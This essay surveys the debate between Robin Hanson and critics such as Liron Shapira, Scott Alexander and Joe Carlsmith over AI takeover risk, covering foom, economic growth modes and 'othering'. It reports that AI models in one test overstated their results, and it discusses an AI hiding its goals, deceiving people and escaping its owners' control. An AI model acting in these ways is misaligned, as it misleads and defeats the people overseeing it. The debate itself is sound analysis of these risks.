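# Robin Hanson's skepticism about AI risk, and the replies of Liron Shapira and Scott Alexander

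## The dispute and who wrote what

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that artificial intelligence (AI) is unlikely to destroy humanity. He expects AI to make the world economy grow many times faster than it does now, and he has described at length a future in which biological humans do almost none of the work. But he rejects the forecast that a single AI system will suddenly gain enough power to overwhelm everyone else and that human extinction may follow. He also rejects the policy that often goes with that forecast, of slowing or stopping AI research until someone has worked out how to control the results.

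Hanson's longest-standing opponent is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who once shared the blog Overcoming Bias with him and who thinks superhuman AI will very probably kill everyone. Liron Shapira, who runs the AI debate series Doom Debates, says he sides with Yudkowsky. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and previously wrote Slate Star Codex, is a friendlier critic than the other two. In *Book Review: Age of Em* (2016), he wrote that Hanson had influenced his thinking more than almost anyone else he had read.

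Much of the argument depends on two terms. Alignment is how closely an AI system's aims and behavior match what its owners, or people in general, want. Foom is a scenario in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it soon becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (Hanson 2022) describes Yudkowsky's version, in which computers remain familiar, weak and slow to improve until one uncontrolled system with very general abilities appears and defeats every other power on Earth.

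### The 2008 debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky first debated the matter in blog posts in 2008. Hanania writes in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that the posts later became an e-book. Alexander, one of thousands of readers who followed the exchange at the time, summarized it in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Hanson thought AI would arrive much as farming and industry had, through many inventions by many people over decades or centuries, with no single moment of change. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers had built roughly human-like systems, more computing power and the systems' own contributions to research would take them far past human ability in anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Alexander wrote that the debate has the standing of the Lincoln–Douglas debates among people who expect technology to transform the human condition.

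Neither man persuaded the other, and Hanson kept returning to the subject. Hanania lists posts by him from "Prefer Law to Values" in 2009 to "Foom Update" in May 2022. In a September 2019 interview with the research group AI Impacts, published as *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later.

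### Alexander and Hanson on *The Age of Em*

Alexander wrote his fullest criticism of Hanson on AI in 2016, in response to a book on another subject, Hanson's *The Age of Em*. The book forecasts a world full of brain emulations, or ems. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. Engineers would make one by scanning a brain at microscopic scale and simulating it neuron by neuron. The em would need no body, could run much faster or slower than the original brain, and could be copied like any other file.

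Most of the book's economics follows from the copying. As Alexander explains, a company with a thousand openings for programmers would find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times. With unlimited labor, wages would fall to the cost of renting an em's hardware. The economy might double every year, month, week or even day. Ordinary humans would be too slow to do useful work, but their savings would grow with the economy and make them extremely rich, provided the ems respected their property. Hanson hoped they would, since rich ems would not want to set a precedent for confiscation. The whole era might last only a year or two of calendar time before something stranger replaced it, possibly superintelligent AI.

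Hanson therefore had to hold that ems would come before ordinary, programmed AI. His main evidence came from informally asking experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come toward human ability in the past twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent. At those rates, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, and Alexander reports the higher figure. Hanson expected ems in roughly a century.

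Alexander thought this a double standard. Published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers put human-level AI less than fifty years away, and Hanson had set them aside in favor of his own conversations. For ems, as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson had asked no neuroscientists and had relied on a few enthusiastic futurists. Alexander also didn't see why the pace of the past twenty years should hold when a larger economy would be putting more money into AI. Hanson replied that extra research funding produces much less than proportionate progress. Alexander looked up the study Hanson cited and found that it was about government spending on agricultural research and crop yields.

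He also argued that copying biology is harder than finding another way to do the same job, which is why engineers built cars without imitating muscle and aircraft without flapping wings. Brain emulation seemed to him an especially hard case. OpenWorm, the leading attempt to simulate a nematode, a worm with very few neurons, would not make bold claims that its model behaved like the animal.

The book's tone also annoyed Alexander. Hanson had compared the foom scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain. Alexander replied that without the villain, the scenario is only that some group builds an AI able to edit its own code and that its intelligence then grows very quickly. He considered this no odder than a civilization passing from humans to ems in a year or two. He thought Hanson's future was the one that resembled science fiction, because it kept recognizably human characters at the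 center of the story. He expected real AI to be "totally inhuman."

The other half of the review concerns whether an em world would be worth having. Alexander imagined an "Ascended Economy," an idea he took from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land, in which companies run by algorithms trade with one another and grow forever without any people. He saw the em world as an early stage of this economy. Employers could give ems the simulated equivalent of stimulants, or take control of their reward centers, until they thought only about the task and had no desire to think about anything else. But he agreed with Hanson that ordinary humans could probably survive alongside such an economy, at least for a while, by living on their investments, which matters for the later dispute.

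Hanson replied on his blog in *Alexander on Age of Em*, observing that Alexander had accepted nearly everything the book says about what would happen if cheap ems came next. They differed on how likely that was and how good the result would be, two topics on which Hanson claimed less expertise. His reply is almost entirely about the second. He wrote that Alexander valued leisure so highly that he could see no worth in people absorbed in their work, which was odd for someone who had a demanding medical job and wrote long essays on the side. Hanson also doubted that stripped-down minds would win in competition. He argued that breaks make workers more productive, wandering thoughts turn up hidden problems, and affection helps people form useful relationships, so employers would have reason to repair and reuse these parts of the mind. He offered no assurances about the long term, however. One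 commenter objected that if an altered em did the same work with 10 percent less computing power, its copies could take over a whole industry, so altering ems would be profitable.

Hanson did not answer the objections about timing, and Alexander has been right about timing so far. Alexander briefly made this point himself in April 2022, in the opening of *Takeoff Speeds*, which is mostly about a later debate between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He wrote that machine learning had progressed a lot faster than brain uploading, which "probably makes [Hanson's] position less relevant than in 2008." He added that Christiano had taken over the case for gradual change.

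That last remark makes the problem less serious for Hanson, because his gradualism does not depend on ems if someone who does not expect them can adopt it. By March 2023, Hanson was writing that AI would probably drive the next economic transition, and that this AI might be ems or something stranger. In a comment on Overcoming Bias that month, he said that he still expected ems and did not think events had proved him wrong about them.

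### Hanson's return to the subject and Shapira's reply

On 23 June 2022, less than three months after Alexander's remark, Hanson complained in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* that the conversation about AI risk had grown much larger and that nobody in it had engaged with him for years. He restated his case for dealing with problems as they appear, and ended by asking readers what he was missing.

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 alarmed many people and brought Hanson a larger audience. Hanson (2023) complained in *AI Risk, Again*, posted on 3 March, that his Twitter feed was full of worriers who called ChatGPT's makers irresponsible and wanted regulation to slow or stop progress. Shapira (2023) replied the next day on the forum LessWrong with *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*.

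Shapira admired Hanson, whose insights he said "blow me away constantly," with AI risk as the one strange exception. He thought Hanson had summarized the foom scenario fairly but had spent most of the post on a world in which superhuman AI exists and humans are still alive. Shapira wrote that if anyone ever gets to study such a world, his own most important predictions will already have failed. He thought the dispute came down to whether software can race far past human control, and that Hanson had written too little about that question. Hanson objected in the comments that Shapira had criticized his use of historical growth rates without offering any other way to estimate them.

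Shapira wrote "Contra Hanson on AI Risk," which is easy to credit to Alexander because many of Alexander's titles have the same form. Alexander's "Contra Hanson On Medical Effectiveness," from April 2024, disputes Hanson's view that much medical care does little for health. The 2024 *Sitemap* for Alexander's blog lists two follow-ups, both on health care, and no title that answers Hanson on AI.

Alexander does not seem to have answered Hanson on AI in 2023 either. That March he disagreed with another economist, Tyler Cowen, who had told people not to worry about AI, as the blog Further or Alternatively noted in *AI risks* (2023). The entry *Hanson* in a wiki of the Astral Codex Ten archive lists five posts that mention Hanson between July 2021 and May 2024, none from 2023. But the entry is incomplete, since it omits the post on medical effectiveness, so it is not conclusive.

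Hanson published two more pieces on the subject in April 2023, one on Overcoming Bias and one in the magazine Quillette. His main charge in the Quillette essay, *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, is that people "other" AIs partly out of prejudice and partly out of fear of change (quoted in Panickssery, 2023, a forum post with the same title). Hanson and Shapira debated in July 2024.

### How far apart they stand

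People in this field often state their position as a P(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method can produce this number, and that some people mean literal extinction while others include lesser disasters. In the table below, the 2023 figures come from a list in Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), and his own from *My AI Opinions* (2026).

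| Who | P(doom) | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hanson | below 1% | 2024 |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | 2% | 2023 |
| William MacAskill, philosopher | 3% | 2023 |
| Median machine learning researcher in Katja Grace's survey | 5–10% | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | 10–20% | 2023 |
| Scott Alexander | 20% | 2026 |
| Average person working in AI alignment | about 30% | 2023 |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 35% | 2023 |
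| Liron Shapira | around 50% | 2024 |
| Holden Karnofsky, philanthropist (on a related question) | 50% | 2023 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | above 90% | 2023 |

Shapira's P(doom) has been stable. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) recalls debating him in 2025, when Shapira's estimate was still roughly 50 percent. Robins' own estimate rose about fivefold in a year, from 3.38 percent to 17.42 percent.

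Hanson's figure is low even among people who are not especially alarmed. In *AI Risk, Again*, he complained that worriers often argue in the manner of Pascal's wager, so that any tiny chance of the nightmare scenario could justify large cuts in AI progress. Shapira replied that this misdescribes them. As he recalled the surveys, over a third of people working in AI put the risk at 5 percent or more, and he argued that a 5 percent chance of extinction is reason enough to worry without Pascal's reasoning. The figures in the table support Shapira, though someone who starts from Hanson's estimate will still think most of the others are worrying about something improbable.

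Alexander's 20 percent is his probability that the first AIs humans could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity, given the effort companies now make on safety. He would put it at 50 percent if companies did only what normal commercial incentives encouraged. *My AI Opinions* is not a reply to Hanson, but Alexander disagrees with him on this point, since Hanson expects ordinary incentives to provide most of the safety needed. Alexander also sees a 30 percent chance that, if humanity escapes elimination, something else will permanently curtail its potential, such as partly misaligned AI, a regime with abhorrent values, or a war or engineered plague along the way. Thirty percent of the remaining 80 percent is 24 percent, which brings the total to 44 percent. That is close to Shapira's number if doom is defined broadly, though some of the added risk doesn't come from AI.

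Hanson and Alexander disagree partly about what counts as a catastrophe. Hanson sees much to be said for a future in which ems run the world and humans survive as a rich but irrelevant minority. Alexander thinks that future might lead to what he would call a catastrophe. Definitions explain much less of the gap between Hanson and Shapira. By doom, Shapira means extinction, and he expects it to come from a system that no one can control any longer. Hanson thinks such a system is very unlikely to appear.

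## Gradual growth or a sudden takeover by one system

Hanson's forecast of how AI will arrive starts from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of total world output over the past two million years. No one measured output for nearly all of that time, so Hanson used figures that the economic historian Brad De Long had estimated from population by assuming that most people lived close to subsistence. Hanson replaced the earliest figures with newer population estimates from genetics.

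The data fit a small number of growth modes, long eras in which the world economy doubles at a roughly steady rate. The table shows Hanson's simplest model, which adds four exponential curves. Its first row is the growth of animal brains, which he includes as a precursor although it is not economic growth. Each speed-up is the previous doubling time divided by the new one. The last column is the present doubling time of 15 years divided by the speed-up in that row.

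| Growth mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up | Next doubling time if the speed-up recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | – |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | about 148 | 5 weeks |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | about 267 | 3 weeks |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | about 15 | 1 year |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | about 4 | 4 years |

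Hanson found the unnamed row hard to interpret. It seems to be there only because the industrial revolution was slow and the model needs an extra curve to describe it. Counting that row as part of industry makes industry about 57 times faster than farming, and 15 years divided by 57 is about three months.

Hanson prefers a second model, which has only three economic modes and lets each change be quick or slow. It combines two modes of size x and y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), so their sizes simply add when a is 1. The bigger mode takes over at once when a is large, and the change is very gradual when a is close to 0. The best fit for a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which makes sense if farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor. It was 0.094 for industry, since industry and farming helped each other. In this model, the economy doubles every 6.3 years once industry is fully developed,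 a rate the world had not yet reached, and every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks in the next mode.

The economy would need some years to reach such a speed. In Hanson's worked example, the new mode raises the growth rate by a barely noticeable 6 percent in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. In *AI Risk, Again*, Hanson expected the AI-driven transition to take roughly a decade, and output to double every few months or faster afterward. His alternative to foom is therefore also fast, but the change would spread across many firms and countries over several years, while people watched it happen.

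Hanson's history makes a great acceleration believable, but his numbers are less firm than they look, and they can't support a particular doubling time. His estimates for the next transition ranged from 1963 to 2162, depending on which past mode he used as a guide and what he assumed the modes had in common. He also tested both models on data up to 1900. The simple one forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold, but the one he prefers forecast only 22-fold. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), from a few months before the paper's first version, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. One commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a statistical model of the same history,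 doubted that elaborate mathematics gives more insight here than verbal debate, because the data are so bad.

It also describes the world as a whole, so it cannot show who would get the growth. For that, Hanson relies on a separate observation, that fast-growing parts of an economy almost always slow down once they run into the limits of the whole. In the 2024 debate he told Shapira that a single region or group can rarely outpace everyone else for long. Shapira replied in his commentary on the debate, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis* (2024), that humans have been accelerating while apes have been losing their habitat, and that horses dropped out of the economy when people stopped needing them for transport. Shapira's argument is stronger. The world seems to grow together partly because Hanson's figures leave out those who fell behind, and humans started as a small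 population in one region.

### Lumpiness and the conditions for foom

Hanson's other evidence against foom concerns lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that the most-cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of that field's citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a lump, but he thought it no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

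Lumpiness also affects whether early precautions make sense. Suppose human-level AI is on average 200 years away. If it could arrive in a single leap at any time, there is a half-percent chance of it next year, and Hanson agreed that this would justify early precautions. If it needs thousands of small advances, it will arrive fairly close to the expected date and almost certainly not next year. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he wrote that "fast" has not meant "lumpy," even during the industrial revolution.

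Hanson thinks foom would require much more than an extremely lumpy advance. In *AI Risk, Again* he imagined a small project that stumbles on one innovation potent enough to set off foom. The innovation would have to help with nearly every important task, and the project would have to keep it from rivals while the growth lasted. The system would have to manage the internal coordination problems of enormous size. It would also have to be an agent with its own plans and goals rather than a mere tool, and its behavior would have to turn radically against its owners' wishes without their noticing in time.

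Hanson considers each of these somewhat unlikely and multiplies their probabilities. Shapira's commentary on the debate has a similar list of seven conditions and gives each a probability of 50 percent, which makes the chance of all seven 1 in 128, or about 0.8 percent. Shapira called this a known trick, because a safe outcome also requires many conditions, such as excellent security at AI companies and regulators who step in at the right moments, and multiplying their probabilities would make safety look improbable. Hanson answered that if the conditions tend to occur together, Shapira should be able to name the underlying event that causes them all.

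Whether the conditions are correlated can change the result a great deal. Suppose there are five conditions, each with a probability of 0.24. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.24⁵, or about 0.0008. Suppose instead that none of them can hold unless one underlying fact is true, that this fact has a probability of 0.3, and that if it is true, each condition independently has a probability of 0.8. Each condition still has an overall probability of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, but the chance that all five hold is 0.3 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.098, which is more than a hundred times higher.

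The underlying fact Shapira proposes is that some algorithm can pursue goals far better than a human brain can, and that researchers will find it soon. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, his replies to the separate conditions all depend on this claim. He argues that a superintelligent system could build its own highly productive economy from scratch, so it wouldn't need the human one. Coordinating its own parts would be easy compared with everything else it could do. And if the system were not openly an agent, it would still contain something like one, so a small modification would make the whole system an agent.

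A commenter under the post, probably Hanson, points out that the argument is circular. One AI is vastly more intelligent than all the others only after foom, so its intelligence cannot explain how it got through the early stages, when its owners could still see and control it. This objection works well against the first two replies, since a system that can build an economy from nothing has already won. It works less well against the third, because people can turn a tool into an agent at any stage.

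Radically changed values are harder to fit into Shapira's account. He argued that if a system improves by orders of magnitude and has goals that conflict with human ones, then monitoring has probably failed. That is reasonable, but it takes the conflicting goals as given. The conditions are surely correlated to some degree, so Hanson's multiplication understates the probability of foom, but Shapira did not show that a single fact would produce all the conditions.

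### Whether past trends apply

Shapira also rejects the outside view, which means predicting a case from the record of similar cases rather than from a model of how it works. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* he imagined that the United States accidentally drops a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York and someone asks whether it will kill all humans. The sensible way to answer is to work out what the energy would do and how losing a region 300 miles wide would affect the economy. Nobody would object that the explosion takes minutes while past economic transitions took far longer. Shapira could find no stated rule for ignoring growth trends in the case of the bomb but using them in the case of AI. He suspected that people first work out the answer from causes and then pick a trend that fits it.

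The usual defense of the outside view is that people who expect to finish a project in a month often take a year. Shapira knew this argument but thought it showed only that one should correct for a known bias.

Hanson complained in the comments that Shapira gave no other way to estimate growth rates. He also wrote that Shapira was appealing to uncertainty and then adding several unlikely assumptions. Shapira replied that some possible AI designs can plan their way to almost any outcome, that these designs are probably simple, and that he saw no reason why the path to the first of them should be long.

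The bomb example does show that Hanson needs a rule for choosing which past regularity to carry forward. In his own paper, that choice moved the predicted date of the next transition by decades. But physicists can calculate a bomb's effects from a well-tested theory of explosions. There is no comparable theory of how much more capable an AI becomes when it improves its own design, and Shapira's reply about simple designs doesn't give a rate. Without such a theory, past rates of innovation are some evidence about future ones, even if they are weak evidence about an unprecedented event.

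### The 2024 debate

When Hanson and Shapira met in July 2024, Shapira said he was trying to find the cruxes rather than win. A crux is a belief that would change a person's conclusion if they gave it up.

Hanson and Shapira disagreed about what to measure. Hanson tracks the share of jobs that machines do more cheaply than people, and thought it "not at all crazy" that people might still do some jobs better in 2100. Shapira tracks what he calls optimization power, meaning how many kinds of goals a system can reach and how well. At the time of their debate, self-driving cars had put few drivers out of work, but Shapira was impressed that they could handle the whole San Francisco Bay Area. Hanson did not see how optimization power differed from the general capacity of the world economy.

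This dispute rested on a disagreement about why humans dominate other animals. Hanson credits culture, meaning the ability to notice what others do and copy the useful parts. He thought a brain a quarter the size of ours might have been enough. Shapira credits the brain itself, pointing out that evolution kept enlarging it until babies' heads could barely fit through the mother's pelvis. He took this as a sign that a little more intelligence brings large returns and that machines will go well past the human level. A commenter on Shapira's 2023 post sided mostly with Hanson, citing Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* for the view that humans are unusual mainly in how well they pass on knowledge. If Hanson is right about culture, a single, highly intelligent machine would be less formidable than Shapira thinks.

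In his account of culture, Hanson had said that growth comes from inventing things and spreading them, and that spreading usually matters more. Shapira answered that a discovery could reach every part of one large AI in under a millisecond. He also mentioned AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules, without the books and past games that human players study. These are good reasons to expect rapid growth, but they are reasons to expect a takeover only if other AIs cannot make or copy the same discoveries, a point Hanson returned to several times. When Shapira described an AI manipulating everyone on the internet at once, Hanson said that might work if there were only one such AI, but not if there were billions at similar levels.

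They also disagreed about how much warning there would be. Hanson said he would look more closely if the rate of job automation rose substantially and the companies supplying it earned more revenue. Shapira compared this to a species of tiger noticing the industrial revolution. The tigers have decades to respond, but they adapt by evolving, which takes hundreds of thousands of years. Hanson replied that animals had very little ability to monitor threats or coordinate against them, whereas people have institutions for both. He conceded that the future of AI is very hard to predict, but asked how that uncertainty justifies a 50 percent chance that everyone dies within a generation.

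In his commentary, Shapira added that his forecast of doom doesn't depend on how fast foom happens. An AI that took years or decades to outmaneuver humanity would still be fast enough, unless people had learned to align it or had raised their own intelligence to match. Not needing a sudden leap makes his position easier to defend, but it also grants Hanson much of the time he expects people to have for finding problems in working systems.

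### Earlier fears of automation

Hanson has often pointed out that people have had similar fears before. In *AI Risk, Again* he wrote that bursts of worry about automation have come roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s. Each time, impressive demonstrations led people to fear that machines would soon do all human work, and they were wrong.

Shapira does not count these episodes as evidence against his view. He believes that AI progress reinforces itself once it passes a threshold near human-level ability. He compared this to a pile of uranium, where a chain reaction grows only once each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other to split.

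Alexander discussed this type of argument in general in *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), which examines a comparison between fear of AI and old fears of coffee. He answered that people have also worried about things that did happen, so no one can tell from one false alarm whether AI is another.

Hanson's argument from past false alarms is stronger than the one about coffee, because his alarms were repeatedly raised about the same technology and for much the same reason. It is a fair warning against using demonstrations to judge how close machines are to human ability. But those alarms would have been false whether or not Shapira's threshold exists, since no machine had come near it. Evidence about the threshold has to come from what happens as AI systems become able to do AI research.

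### Evidence from 2026

The independent evaluator METR has now produced such evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) used the company's internal data to estimate how quickly its models were improving. On well-specified tasks, they were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This is an early stage of the feedback Shapira worries about. It is also what the start of Hanson's transition might look like, though much sooner than he expected. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away.

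In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that the models had not seen, a task closer to finding the single potent innovation that foom requires. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. So AI can speed up research a good deal and still be poor at finding major new ideas alone, which fits Hanson's picture of many small improvements.

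Agency, one of Hanson's conditions, is no longer an unlikely extra step. In March 2023 he wrote that the new chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, which would be broadly capable agents that improve themselves and hide their intentions. Companies have since built agents on purpose, because customers want them, though these agents do not necessarily have hidden intentions. OpenAI sells personal agents that browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, December 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts for Meta's rival agent in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, October 2026). In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents finished 46 percent of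 the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March.

Most of this evidence is about faster progress in general, but one project increases its lead only if it progresses faster than its rivals. Suppose a company is six months ahead and every company's research doubles in speed. The leader is still ahead by the same amount of progress, but rivals can now make that progress in three months. If only the leader's research doubles in speed, then after a year it is ahead by eighteen months of progress at the old pace. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, and OpenAI's figures measure something different, so neither shows whether the leader is speeding up more than its rivals. But two competing companies both report large gains from using AI in research, which is some evidence against one company getting far ahead of the rest.

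Secrecy could still change this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The company evidently believes it has knowledge worth protecting that its rivals lack, which is one of the conditions Hanson thought unlikely. But his scenario requires the secret to last until one system outweighs the rest of the world, and a doubled rate of improvement at one company is very far from that.

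## Whether fear of AI is fear of unfamiliar descendants

Hanson has another argument, which does not depend on how suddenly AI arrives. In a blog post of April 2023, he wrote that much of what people fear from AI was going to happen anyway, because their human descendants would come to hold values they dislike. He started from three premises:

1. Human culture is very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail.
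2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
3. Technology and the economy will probably come to change more than fifty times faster within the next century or so.

Hanson concluded that our descendants will soon have very different values, beliefs and behavior, and so will be unaligned with us, like the AIs people worry about. If the change comes soon enough, these descendants will live alongside us, with more power than us and conflicting aims.

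At fifty times today's rate, a decade brings 500 years of change. A forty-year-old would turn fifty in a world at least as foreign to them as ours would be to a visitor from 1526. In his post, Hanson also mentions a decade with a thousand years of change, which would take a hundredfold speed-up. The fiftyfold figure fits his forecast of an economy that doubles every few months.

The second premise is doubtful for biological humans at such speeds. People take about two decades to grow up, and they pick up many of their values when young. An economy that doubles every four months doubles nine times in three years, which is too short for a new generation to grow up. The minds that changed most would be ems or other AIs, which can start work as adults. So it is hard to reach Hanson's conclusion while ignoring AI, as he says he does. Human values may well drift just as far over several centuries,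 but nobody now alive would live with the result. The slow drift still helps his argument, because few people worry about what humans will value in the year 2500.

### How this future differs from foom

Hanson conceded three differences between this future and foom. In foom, the descendants are machines rather than children whom parents have raised, though he asked whether that could really matter so much. The change is also much faster, and in his view implausibly fast. Finally, a single AI that takes over is less likely than a whole changing world to respect the property of obsolete humans, though he thought it far from assured that older minds could retire on their investments even in the ordinary future.

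One reader pointed out that Hanson had not highlighted the most obvious difference, which is that everyone dies. In notes added to the post, Hanson wrote that most respondents worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans. They presumed that the humans would still share much more of what we value, but in his view they couldn't explain much about why. He asked how sure they were that human descendants whose culture had changed that much would be far less likely than AIs to kill earlier generations.

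A reader of Hanson's blog argued that any culture our biological descendants develop will stay within the range that human minds can have. Children in every culture inherit much the same brain, with the same capacity for pain and for attachment to others. An AI need not have any of this. Hanson has accepted that AI could in principle hold any values. But he expects AIs, at least in the shorter run, to work in or near roles that humans have held, and he thinks that culture, genetic engineering and modifications to emulated human brains could also change human values greatly.

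*Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes 2026) defends the distinction that Hanson questions. In 2010 the bioethicist Nick Agar argued, against James Hughes and three other advocates of enhancement, that radically enhanced humans would become a hostile, alien ruling class. Hughes still thinks the argument is weak against gradual, democratic enhancement of humans. But he considers it strong against completely alien machine minds, because a power that people cannot understand would rule them even if it were benevolent.

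### Othering

Hanson calls the attitude he opposes "othering." In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* he describes it as marking out a group for suspicion, exclusion, hostility or domination. People do this when they expect a conflict or see a chance to dominate, and think a united front will serve them better than trading and exchanging ideas with the other side. But he argues that over the last few centuries, countries have usually gained more by bringing enemies into their world through trade than by trying to control or destroy them.

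Hanson later made othering his main explanation of the dispute. In May 2023, after more than a dozen conversations with people with a wide range of opinions, he wrote in *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* that their differences were best explained by how strongly each person favored the human side of an us-and-them divide between humans and AIs. He added that hardly any other divide makes people so partial.

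Hanson also attributes fear of AI to a general fear of change. Over four decades among futurists, he noticed that audiences are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes it in plausible detail. Most people then avoid alarm by dismissing the description as science fiction. They could no longer do that once chatbots appeared, much as they couldn't fifty years ago when they saw a vivid picture of a nuclear-powered future and in effect voted against it. He thinks people would have voted against most changes in history if they had understood them beforehand, and he worries that they will now stop AI, then the next change, until progress ends.

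Hanson's claim that fear of AI is fear of unfamiliar descendants is about why people are afraid, and it could be true even if AI is very dangerous. People fear snakes partly by instinct, for example, and some snakes are venomous. The origin of a fear counts against it only when the person has no better reason for it, and Yudkowsky and Shapira have given reasons that readers can examine without knowing how either of them feels.

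Even as psychology, the claim rests mostly on Hanson's impressions, and some people don't fit it. Hughes has defended radical changes to human nature for many years and still wants strict limits on machine minds. One could also explain Hanson's calm psychologically. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), another essay for Quillette, he wrote that he was disappointed that the world had held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and new financial assets, and that it would otherwise have flying cars. A critic might say that someone so frustrated with caution will tend to see too much of it everywhere, though that wouldn't show whether AI is safe.

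### Carlsmith's reply

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the charge in a January 2024 essay, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* As he reconstructs Hanson's argument, people fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless. In this reconstruction, Hanson considers both beliefs false and concludes that the extra fear is an arbitrary partiality toward one's own group.

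In this version, the psychological claim is the conclusion, and the argument depends on its second step. Carlsmith first answers some simpler forms of the accusation. Yudkowsky and people like him are generally willing to care about the welfare of AIs that can feel, and they don't mind that such minds would run on silicon. Carlsmith also says that some differences are good grounds for fear. If Bob likes murder and is about to gain a lot of power, his neighbors may reasonably try to control him. Tolerance has always had limits of this kind, and any account of why a person may own a laptop but not a slave has to rely on some difference between the two.

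Carlsmith nonetheless agrees with Hanson on a good deal, including that people have a long history of assuming that those who are merely different are murderous. He worries that humanity will treat digital minds horribly, and he thinks people who discuss AI risk pay too little attention to how their aims might conflict with those minds' interests.

For the second step, Hanson has to show either that AIs will be more like us than the worriers expect or that future humans will be less like us. To support the first claim, he argues that companies will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans so that they can fill jobs humans have done, and that law and social pressure will restrain AIs as they do people. Carlsmith finds this under-argued, because an AI trained to fit into the human economy may still not have values much like human ones. He also thinks Hanson takes for granted that the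 incentives that now protect people from murder and violent overthrow will still work when AIs hold most of the hard power. He therefore thinks Hanson misses much of the central worry.

Carlsmith spends only a few sentences on this objection, and Hanson has a partial answer to it. In the Quillette essay, he accepts that AIs might act strangely in unusual situations and deceive people when they can get away with it. He says humans do the same, which is why employers test workers in unusual situations and watch them more closely when circumstances change. This helps as long as people can still correct the problems that tests reveal, but it doesn't answer Carlsmith's point about a time when they no longer can.

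Carlsmith is more interested in the other half, the claim that future humans will be very different from us. He doubts that the ancient Greeks, after reflection, would be as horrified by modern values as Hanson supposes. But he is willing to assume that human values will drift until future people are no better, from our point of view, than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips, a standard example of a worthless goal. Anyone who wants the future to have value would then have a reason to exert more control over human values as well, but no reason to worry less about AI. The assumption also bears only on whether the future will be good, so it does not reduce the danger that AIs will kill people.

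Hanson usually replies that we are glad the Greeks did not impose their values on us. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad test, because nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. Beings who wanted to maximize suffering would also be glad that nobody had prevented them. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves, after full reflection, would be glad that they had left us alone. On a traditional view of moral progress, they would. If we could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he would come to agree and see that stopping abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

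But Hanson thinks competition, chance, and economic and technological change have driven most changes in values, rather than reasoning. So he seems to believe that the Greeks would be horrified by us even after reflection, and also that we should be as relaxed about our successors as he wishes the Greeks had been about theirs. Carlsmith calls this a recipe for being horrified by the future, and asks why that would be good.

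This is the strongest objection to Hanson's comparison. Hanson could answer that nobody's present values deserve that much authority over the future, but he would then have to say what makes one future better than another. Carlsmith notes that Hanson doesn't usually say how alien is too alien. As Carlsmith understands him, Hanson expects even unrestrained competition to produce a varied and interesting world that keeps some legacies of the present.

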